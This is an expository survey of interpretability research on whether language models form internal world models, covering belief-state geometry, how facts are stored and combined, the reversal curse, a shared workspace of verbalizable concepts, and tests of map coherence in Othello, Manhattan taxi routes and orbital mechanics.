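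The trained transformer represented such situations differently. Distances between its internal vectors corresponded closely to distances between the correct belief states (R² = 0.95) and much less closely to distances between the next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). This structure was visible only in all the layers taken together, not in any single layer. A transformer can also solve the task perfectly without a linear code for the beliefs, as someone has shown by choosing the weights by hand. Shai and colleagues did not test whether their networks compute the update formula.

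### Why models learn what the next token doesn't need

A network can learn things that don't help it predict the next token, even though training compares each prediction only with that token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain this by tracing how the correction from each loss reaches the weights. In Charniak's story about the presents, for example, the fact that Jack already has a top may not help predict the next word after Penny mentions it, but it does help several words later, when she says what Jack will do with a second one.

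In *direct learning*, the loss on the next word changes how the network represents the current one. The network learns about Jack's top this way only if the top helps predict that next word.

*Pre-caching* works through attention. When the network predicts what Jack will do, it can use the vector from the earlier point in the text where Penny mentioned his top. The correction from the later loss travels back along the same path and improves that earlier vector, so the network learns to store information that later predictions will need.

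*Circuit sharing* occurs because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If training adjusts the weights to compute who owns what because this helped in one sentence, the model will do the same computation in other sentences, including where it has no immediate use.

Rofin and colleagues prove that the three routes together account for the entire correction. They then blocked the routes separately. They removed pre-caching by stopping corrections from flowing back through attention to earlier tokens, and limited circuit sharing by giving the network one set of weights for the first part of a sequence and another for the rest.

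In one test, ten random tokens were followed by ten tokens chosen from whichever had been most frequent. Keeping count doesn't help predict the random tokens, but it is essential for predicting the later ones. During the random part, networks with both routes blocked had the weakest record of the count, and restoring either route improved it. In a harder test, the later tokens depended on which token had most often followed the letter A. This takes two steps of attention, one to detect that the previous token was an A and another to collect the tokens that came after an A. Networks without pre-caching could not learn this task at all.

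The same method shows which parts of an Othello board a network learns best. Rofin and colleagues called a disc useful if flipping it would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. They trained a network on random games and fitted linear probes. They then repeated the training run exactly, measuring how much each route pushed the board's representation toward its final form. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for this influence.

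| Route | Useful discs | Useless discs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless discs, the influence of direct learning was indistinguishable from zero. The network still learned them through the other two routes, but probes read them less accurately than useful discs, and the gap grew in deeper layers. The numbers come from a single training run and cover only the 16 central squares, but they help explain earlier reports that Othello networks tend to confuse boards with the same legal moves.

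Pre-caching also matters for natural language. Rofin and colleagues trained tiny models on simple children's stories, and blocking pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, which roughly halves the typical probability of the correct token. Probes could identify parts of speech about equally well with and without pre-caching, so the models picked up simple grammar through direct learning. Pre-caching contributed more to the models' representation of how far into the story a passage was.

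Their results for Gemma 2, a language model from Google, suggest that the model's ability to look ahead comes largely from information it is already using for the next word. The researchers deleted thousands of features one at a time, each a direction in the model's vectors identified by an interpretability tool called a sparse autoencoder. Features whose deletion mostly affected later tokens were less useful for forecasting those tokens in advance than features whose deletion mostly affected the next one. This is evidence against thinking of pre-caching as planning.

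### How statistics shape a map

In Othello, the layout of the board is hard to separate from the statistics of the moves. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* separates them in a simpler world, where a walker moves left, right, up or down on a grid and must reach a target after exactly 20 steps. Every route that ends at the target is equally likely. The model receives up to eight moves and predicts the next one after each, but it is never given the walker's position.

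Suppose the walker has to return to its starting point and, after eight moves, is two squares to the right of it. With 12 moves left, the correct probabilities for the next move are 34% for left, 17% for right and 24% each for up and down. The order of the first eight moves doesn't affect these probabilities. To predict the whole remaining route, an observer needs only the walker's position and the number of moves it has made.

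The transformers learned almost exactly this. After the attention step, three quantities explained between 86% and 99% of the variation in their vectors: the horizontal and vertical position, each divided by the number of moves, and a measure of time close to the logarithm of that number.

The researchers also worked out how attention computes the position. The network represents left and right as opposite vectors, and does the same for up and down. Attention takes a nearly equal average over all the moves so far, so opposite moves cancel. After right, right, up and down, for example, the average is half a square to the right, which is the walker's position divided by four, the number of moves. The calculation doesn't depend on the order of the moves, and the network discards that order.

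In other versions of the task, the walker had two possible targets or had to avoid obstacles. These changes altered the correct probabilities for the next move but not the grid. Just after attention, networks trained on different versions had very similar representations, with a similarity of 0.95 to 0.97 out of 1 among those that had learned their task well. The next layer converted this shared map into the probabilities for each network's own task, and the representations diverged. For instance, the similarity between the one-target network and a small obstacle network fell from 0.82 to 0.43.

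The shared map also kept details that were not needed to predict the next move. At three positions in the obstacle version, the walker can move only up or down, with the same probabilities at each. The network still represented these positions differently, and the rest of the walk depends on which one the walker is in.

The data therefore determine much of what the map contains. It records the features of the past that affect the future and omits the order of moves, which does not affect it. But the form of the map also depends on the type of network. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, reached the same minimal loss without forming a separate map, so low loss alone does not guarantee a representation that is easy to recognize. Position and time were still readable from their vectors, but mixed with other information.

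### Beyond closed worlds

Othello-GPT, the Mess3 transformer and the grid walkers are small models in closed worlds. Each world has fixed rules and a short list of symbols, and the researchers know the correct hidden state. The machines that Shai and colleagues used had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, while a modern language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. Shai and colleagues point out that a complete belief state for natural language, or even for a board game, would have more dimensions than a model's vectors. A language model would have to compress the belief state, and nobody knows which parts it would keep.

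Researchers have begun to look for belief states in models trained on ordinary text. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models prompts of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q ...", generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of the 40, so those are unlikely to have been in the language models' training data. The language models' predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then leveled off, without any change to their weights. Linear probes recovered the correct belief states with best R² scores of 0.83 to 0.99.

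Shuffling the beliefs destroyed this result, but that control does not rule out the possibility that an untrained network would also score highly. The interventions are more convincing. Balcells and colleagues replaced the part of the vector that the probe had identified. Predictions stayed nearly as good when they put in the appropriate belief, but became much worse when they put in an unrelated one. Pretraining on text had apparently given these models a general ability to track hidden states, at least for machines chosen because the models could predict them well. The experiment does not show that the models use this ability to follow the characters in a story.

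*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. A Gemma model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its internal vectors in one of eight directions. About once every 20 tokens, the direction changed to one of its two neighbors on an imaginary ring. The documents looked normal, but the direction slightly affected the choice of words. A new 110-million-parameter model, trained only on this text, learned to track the hidden direction. A probe of its vectors identified the correct direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with access to the original model's probabilities and 12.5% for random guessing.

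The probe recovered the full belief state less well, with an R² of 0.49. A second model, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring, still scored 0.41. Most of the first model's success therefore came from clues in the recent words, and learning how the direction changes added only a little. Jerpelea put the hidden variable in the text himself, so the result shows that a model can learn such a variable from realistic text, but does not show which variables models learn from human writing.

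Nobody has a list of the correct hidden states for human writing. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 for groups of features arranged like a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. A group can have this shape by accident if each feature responds to a different kind of text, so he tested whether a position inside the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five of 13 candidate groups passed, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. Only one of the five also changed the model's writing clearly more than the random groups did when he pushed the model toward a corner. The corners of that group appeared to stand for first, second and third person, though the second-person corner was hard to identify even in text he had not altered. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

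## How language models store facts and combine them

Predicting human writing requires a large store of separate facts, unlike predicting Othello moves. The rules of Othello determine the board after any list of moves, but the Eiffel Tower's location in Paris doesn't follow from any rule. A language model has to store that fact in its weights, retrieve it when a prompt requires it, and sometimes combine it with another fact.

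### Where the facts are

After attention, each layer of a transformer passes every token's vector through a feed-forward network. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that these networks work like a memory made of keys and values:

FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the token's current vector. Each neuron i has a key kᵢ, which the network compares with x, and a value vᵢ, which it adds to the token's vector if the match is good. The function f turns poor matches into roughly zero. Suppose the vector at "Tower" in "the Eiffel Tower" matches one key with a score of 4 and no others. The network then adds four times that neuron's value, and if the value points toward "Paris", later layers can read the city from the result. In a real model, each fact is spread across many neurons, which also contribute to many other facts.

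In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues supported this picture by changing the weights of one feed-forward layer in a language model so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then used the new location in differently worded prompts too. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark summarize this line of work as locating facts in the early and middle feed-forward layers, usually at the last token of the subject's name.

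Transformers can also store facts outside their feed-forward layers. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained some models without any feed-forward layers, and after enough training these stored almost as much per parameter as ordinary ones.

### How much fits

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much knowledge a language model can store by training models on biographies of invented people. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton and studied communications at MIT. They chose these details at random, so a model could not guess them and had to store them. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, so a date takes 16 bits to specify. The birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun bring the total to about 48 bits per person, not counting the name.

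Researchers trained models on text about as many as 20 million invented people and used each model's accuracy to calculate the fewest bits it must have stored. When a model had seen each fact 1,000 times, it stored about 2 bits per parameter, so 24 parameters were enough for one person's details. When it had seen each fact only 100 times, it stored 1 bit per parameter.

At the higher rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. However, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a calculation by Lu and colleagues that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

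Web text is also a worse source of facts than clean biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven of every eight training tokens came from useless text, a model's capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token at the start of each useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of two. The models learned which passages were worth storing without any instruction about what the token meant. The name of a reliable website at the top of a page could have the same effect.

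In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) got a higher figure by training small models on random strings of tokens. Each string was 64 tokens long and contained 704 bits of information. They used the trained models' predictions to compress the strings and measured how many bits this saved. The savings grew as they added training strings, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

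The two estimates differ less than they appear to. Morris and colleagues attribute the lower one to quantization (storing each weight with less precision), but Allen-Zhu and Li derived it from accuracy and tested quantization separately. The gap more likely comes from differences in the data and the length of training. In one of Morris and colleagues' experiments, a model trained about 256 times on each of 8 million strings stored little more than half as much as it did from smaller sets. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that fewer exposures reduced storage.

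By either figure, a language model has too little capacity to work mainly by looking up its training text. The smallest Llama 3 model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorize only about 0.002 bits per token.

Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorized individual passages until their capacity was full. When trained on still more text, they memorized less of each passage and predicted new text better. One explanation is that a full model can lower its loss further only by sharing information between passages. When the training set was large and free of duplicates, the models could complete passages from it about as often as passages they had never seen, so their correct completions came from general patterns in the language. This supports the earlier argument that limited capacity favors general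 solutions over narrow links, although these patterns could be regularities of style as well as facts about the world.

### Facts that a model stores but cannot retrieve

A model can store a fact and still be unable to answer a question about it. In an earlier paper, the same two researchers gave a model a single biography of each invented person, with fixed wording. The model learned to reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. They then trained it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half, where it got almost no questions right. A model trained on several wordings of each biography, with the sentences in different orders, answered most of them correctly.

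This happens because training reinforces any clue that helps predict the next token. If the sentence about MIT always follows the sentence about Princeton, the model can predict "MIT" from the whole preceding passage without ever linking it to Anya. A question such as "Where did Anya Briar Forger study?" contains her name but not the rest of the passage, so it does not trigger the stored fact. When the training text uses several wordings, her name is the only clue that appears in all of them. Probes confirmed this. After varied training, they could read a person's university from the vector at the person's name, but after training on one wording, they could usually read it only just before the university appeared.

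Repeating a fact is therefore different from stating it in many ways. Well-known facts appear online in thousands of wordings, but an obscure one may appear in a single sentence that hundreds of websites have copied. In the capacity experiments, models trained on biographies with fixed wording also stored about 2 bits per parameter, so capacity is only an upper limit on the knowledge anyone can get out of a model.

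When the researchers added many differently worded biographies of one group of people to the training data, the model also became better at answering questions about a second group, whose biographies appeared in only one wording. It had apparently learned a general way to link facts to names.

### Maps of place and time

Most stored facts are related to others. Paris is north of Lyon and east of Brest, and a model could store these as separate facts or derive both from a map. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for such a map in Llama 2, a family of base models from Meta. They gave the models the names of almost 40,000 places around the world, recorded the vector at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from these vectors. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and trained probes to predict dates for historical figures,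 works of entertainment and news headlines.

The table gives R² for probes trained on a layer 60% of the way through each model and tested on names left out of the probes' training data. An R² of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

| Names | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
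| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones and sometimes did worse. The larger models had more accurate maps, especially of New York, where many of the places are obscure.

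Some of the geography might come from the probe rather than the model. If a model stored only which country each place is in, a probe could learn the coordinates of each country's center during training and still produce a respectable world map. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe, then tested it on places in that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the geometry is in the model, but note that the model might instead store regions that cross national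 borders.

A stronger objection is that a much simpler system contains much of the same map. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) applied the same kind of probe to static word embeddings, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to occur near it. With one vector for each Wikipedia entry, these embeddings matched a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters at predicting coordinates and the smallest Llama 2 model at predicting years of death. Lyon, for example, appears in text near other French places, and those associations alone provide a good deal of information about its location. Finding a map in a model with a probe is therefore poor evidence of anything more elaborate than word associations. The result does not show that language models lack geographic knowledge, since the embeddings also learned their geography from text.

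A model may contain an accurate map without using it, just as the ripples go unused in Millière and Buckner's pond example. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this with one neuron in the smallest Llama 2 model, whose activity correlated with release dates. They gave the model prompts about a famous song, film and book that ended with "was written in 19". Fixing the neuron's activity at different levels changed the predicted decade in all three cases. The neuron therefore affects what the model writes about dates, but three prompts are too few to show how widely the model uses its representation of time, and the experiment did not test the map of places.

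### Inferring a fact that no document contains

Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), tested whether a model could use geographical knowledge to work out something new. They continued training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements of the distance between a known city and one identified only by an invented label, such as "City 50337". The label stood for Paris, but no training document said so. Afterward the models could often name the city and answer questions about it, such as which country it is in, without seeing any of the distances in the prompt or writing out their reasoning.

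A single distance fits a whole circle of possible locations, so the model had to combine many training examples and use some knowledge of where the real cities are. In other tests, models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of numbers could define the function connecting them or compute its inverse.

The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for complicated structures. The experiments also began with models that already had a concept of Paris, so training may only have attached a new label to that concept, which is easier than forming a new one from scattered clues.

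### The reversal curse

Models often fail at a much simpler inference. Lukas Berglund and colleagues, in *The Reversal Curse* (2023), trained models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models could then say what Uriah Hawthorne had composed, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they were no more likely to give the correct name than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time (for example, Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer), but given the parent, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time.

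The way feed-forward layers store facts suggests why a model that learns a fact in one direction may fail to recall it in the other. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" lowers the loss on her name when his comes first. In key-value terms, the model learns a key that matches Tom Cruise and a value that leads to Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Nothing in that sentence rewards it for learning a key that matches her. People's memories also work better in one direction, which is why the alphabet is hard to recite backward, but a person who has just learned who Tom Cruise's mother is can immediately say who her son is.

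Models can do this too if the statement is in the prompt. The failure therefore comes from how training stores facts, rather than from how the model processes the word "mother". In Treutlein's experiment, a model could compute the inverse of a function because it had learned a rule it could apply in either direction, whereas the celebrity facts have no such rule.

Researchers have found ways to fix the problem. In 2024, Olga Golovneva and colleagues showed that models do much better if they also train on text in reverse order, with names kept intact. In 2025, Shen Nie and colleagues introduced LLaDA, a language model that learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a passage instead of always predicting the next one. On a test with Chinese poems, GPT-4o supplied the next line 83% of the time but the previous line only 34%. LLaDA was worse at the next line but better at the previous one.

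Developers can also include more text that states facts in both directions, as ordinary text already does for famous facts. Models trained from left to right probably still have the problem with facts that appear in only one order, since their training objective has not changed in this respect.

### Two facts in one step

Answering a question can require two stored facts in succession. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They built a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers from features that are easier to interpret, then followed which features activated which others. "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital city, activated by "capital", to produce "Austin". A direct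 path also led from Dallas to Austin without going through Texas.

To test whether the Texas features mattered, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them and activated features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is the same kind of test as the edits to Othello-GPT's board, on a model trained on ordinary text. But they report that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

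Models often fail at such questions even when they know both facts. Mikita Balesni and colleagues trained models on invented facts from separate documents, such as who someone's spouse is and where that spouse was born. The models learned each fact and could combine two of them when they wrote out the intermediate step. Without writing it out, they did no better than chance if both facts were invented, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one.

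One cause is the fixed number of layers. The model has to identify Texas before the layers that store state capitals, or those layers can't use it to look up the capital. Eden Biran and colleagues tested this in 2024 by copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gives the model a second chance to use it. In up to 66% of the cases that had failed, at least one such copy produced the right answer. Writing out the intermediate step has a similar effect, because the word "Texas" then passes through every layer from the beginning.

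Recent models are better at this but still limited. Ryan Greenblatt reported in January 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro, when it had to answer immediately, correctly answered 60% of questions that combined two real facts and 34% of those that combined three. GPT-4 correctly answered about 10% of the two-fact questions. With four facts, every model he tested was at or near chance. Reasoning models avoid much of the problem by writing down the intermediate answers.

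### A shared workspace

The Dallas experiment shows an intermediate concept in one prompt. In a larger Anthropic study from July 2026, Wes Gurnee, who had earlier looked for maps in Llama 2, and his colleagues investigated whether models represent such concepts in a common format that many different computations can use. The study's title, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, refers to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once. The researchers take no position on whether the models have experiences. Neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache discussed the work with one of the researchers while it was in progress, and they write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the report changed partly in response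 to their questions.

Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find the concepts that a model could put into words, including those it doesn't write down. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to a vector in the middle of the model would affect the model's final vectors, at that token and all later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the final vector at the same or a later token t′. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. To read a vector, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then convert the result into word scores the same way the model converts a final vector. This gives a ranked list of words that the vector generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The method also identifies one direction for each word, which the researchers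 can use to make edits.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 included "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the model's activity along the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this test on 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate fact, each time substituting another concept of the same type. The model's top answer changed to match the new concept in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

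Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than exchanging the answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the direction for "spider" worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8", both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth.

The researchers also found a vector for each intermediate concept by averaging the model's vectors over prompts that implied it, such as different descriptions of China. They split each of these averaged vectors into a combination of up to 25 word directions from the lens and a remainder. The word directions accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping them changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When the researchers also prevented the remainder from changing the word directions in later layers, its success rate fell to 6%. These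 two-step answers therefore depend mostly on the part of the model's activity that it can easily express in words.

The steps also appear in order. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 in later layers and 49 in the last few. This fits the earlier explanation that each unwritten step uses some of the model's limited number of layers.

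The workspace matters much less for other tasks. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its workspace. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model had the information in more than one form, and the edit changed only the form it used for answering questions.

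Removing the strongest workspace directions produced a similar pattern over a wider range of tasks. Performance on two-step questions from the researchers' set of short prompts fell from almost perfect to close to zero. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge tests and judgments of sentiment or grammar, but it became much worse on open-ended trivia, translation and summarization. On school mathematics problems, performance fell much less if the model could write out its working.

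In the test most relevant to the knowledge claim, researchers examined whether one representation of a concept works for many questions. They replaced the representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the same edit produced Beijing, Chinese and Asia. We would expect this if the model has a reusable concept of a country that separate computations can use. If it only linked each phrase to its own answer, a single edit would be unlikely to change all three answers correctly.

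However, the edit worked in only 76 of 192 trials across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Failures were most common when the original concept was already weak in the workspace, so the model may have been using another representation that the lens couldn't detect. The lens assigns directions only to single tokens, and many concepts have no single-token name.

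Next-token prediction alone can produce such a workspace, since the researchers also found one in a base model. Post-training changed its contents. For instance, when a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the trained assistant's workspace contained "unsafe" and "dangerous" before the user had finished the message, while the base model's contained words such as "pain" and "now".

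The lens also lists concepts without the relations between them. It can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are active, but not that the model has connected the eight legs to the spider. In Charniak's story, it might find "Jack", "Janet" and "top" without showing whether the model represents the top as Jack's or Janet's.

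## Whether the internal models are coherent or collections of heuristics

A model can contain a readable map and still use it inconsistently. Suppose two taxi routes end at the same corner. A model with a coherent map would allow the same turns from there, whichever route led to it. A model that relied on many separate heuristics might allow a left turn after one route but not the other. A probe that correctly read the corner from the model's vectors both times would not detect this inconsistency.

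### Why legal moves are weak evidence

The usual behavioral test checks whether the model's next move is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a game called cumulative Connect-4 to show how little this test can prove. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns and play until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is legal as long as its column has room.

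On a seven-column board with 1,000 rows, a model that has no information about the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 is right in 99.3% of states. Each column can hold any number of discs from 0 to 1,000 and is full in only one of those 1,001 cases, so all seven columns have room in (1000/1001)⁷ of the possible boards.

A model whose predictions were exactly right in every state would have captured the rules completely, but a model that is almost always right may have captured almost none of them. This is because two very different boards can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, until a column fills up on one of them. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about systems with finitely many states, guarantees that some sequence of moves is legal from one state and illegal from the other. That sequence may be long, however, and a test that looks only one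 move ahead misses any difference that takes more moves to appear.

### Testing for compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues used the theorem to design two tests for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In both tests, a model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every token in the continuation a probability above 1%.

The compression test starts with two sequences that lead to the same state. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the model after the first sequence and check whether it also accepts them after the second. The pair scores 1 if the model accepts them all and 0 if it rejects even one.

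The distinction test compares two sequences that lead to different states, so some continuations are legal after the first but not after the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after the first sequence and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the continuations the model distinguishes in this way that are in fact legal only after the first. The model that gives every column a probability of 1/7 has a recall of zero because it accepts the same continuations after every sequence.

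### A map of Manhattan

In the main experiment, the researchers turned the pickup and drop-off points of Manhattan taxi rides into routes. Each route gives a starting intersection, a destination and a list of compass directions, but not the intersections along the way. The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The researchers trained one transformer on shortest paths, a second on shortest paths with random changes that imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

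The first model found the shortest path for 97% of new start and destination pairs. Linear probes identified the current intersection at least 91% of the time in all three models. The table gives the other scores, where 1 is perfect. The last three columns show how often the model still produced a valid route when the researchers replaced its chosen turn with a random legal one, with the given probability at each step.

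| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

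When each step had a 1% chance of a detour, the shortest-path model's failure rate rose from 1% to 31%. Its training routes average about 40 tokens, so only about a third of trips would have included any detour. A single detour was apparently enough to make the model fail in most cases.

The researchers also drew the street map implied by the routes that the random-walk model produced. Their method kept the real intersections and invented a street only when the real streets could not account for a route. The map still contained streets labeled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others on bridges. About a fifth of the routes used to draw it were invalid, so for comparison the researchers corrupted correct routes at the same rate and drew a map from them. That map was much closer to the real one, which suggests that the model's errors were not just occasional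 mistakes.

However, the model that produced this strange map handled detours best, and 97% of its routes were still valid when half its turns had been replaced. Lowering the cutoff for accepting a continuation from 1% to 0.01% also raises its compression score from about 0.5 to 0.79, while both distinction scores stay at 0.97 or higher. This model seems to have a usable but faulty map, whereas the other two had little that still worked once they left the usual route.

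The same tests gave opposite results for the two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and replacing 10% of its moves with other legal ones left only 5% of its games valid. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and 0.99 and 1.00 on distinction, and such replacements barely affected it. So next-token prediction can produce a coherent model of a board. Random games provide more varied training data because they reach many positions that good players avoid, just as random walks reach corners that no efficient route passes. But the random-game version also had far more games to learn from, so variety may not fully explain its better results.

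Vafa and colleagues also tested eight large language models on puzzles about who sits where among three people. The state in these puzzles is the set of seating arrangements that the clues so far allow. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with enough clues to fix the seating, but it scored only 0.21 on compression. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it gave conflicting verdicts on a further clue about four times out of five. The best score was 0.53, from a version of Qwen 1.5. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers had to prompt them for verdicts because they could not see the token probabilities.

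### From orbits to a law of gravity

A model could pass all these tests and still be unable to apply its knowledge to new problems. Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had found that orbits are ellipses. Newton's laws explained the ellipses and applied to problems that Kepler's laws did not cover. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits had learned anything like Newton's laws.

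Their method, the inductive bias probe, looks at how a model extrapolates from a few examples. For Othello, they made 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset they assigned 0 or 1 at random to every board, so that two move lists leading to the same board always had the same label. They trained a separate copy of the model on each dataset and compared the copies' predictions on new inputs, using two scores:

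R-IB = E[1(m(x) = m(x′)) | φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D-IB = 1 − E[1(m(x) = m(x′)) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

Here φ(x) is the state that input x leads to, m is the model after training on one small dataset, and 1(…) equals 1 if the two predictions match and 0 otherwise. Both scores are averages over many pairs and datasets, rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The first score is high if the model extends a label to other inputs with the same state, and the second is high if it doesn't extend labels to inputs with different states. Despite its name, this probe tests the model's behavior and does not read its vectors.

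The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The network predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet stays where it is.

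They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The predictions were poor. To find the law the predictions implied, the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When they gave a simple nearest-neighbor method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

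We should not take the five formulas literally. When predictions contain large errors, the search fits a formula to those errors, so a new sample produces a different formula. The comparison with the nearest-neighbor method was also somewhat unfair, because that method received each planet's mass directly. The transformer had to infer the mass from the positions, which is hard because a planet's own mass barely affects its orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but it did no better, and its implied law was F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

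In Othello, the pretrained transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time, but it scored 0.70 on respecting the board and 0.62 on distinguishing boards. Without pretraining, the same network scored 0.71 and 0.84. Pretraining lowered the score for distinguishing boards in all five types of network tested.

The reason seems to be that the pretrained networks group boards by their legal moves. The transformer's distinguishing score was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. Networks trained to write out the whole board often got the color of some discs wrong, but the legal moves on the mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one. Rofin and colleagues similarly found that Othello networks represent a disc less accurately if its color doesn't affect the legal moves.

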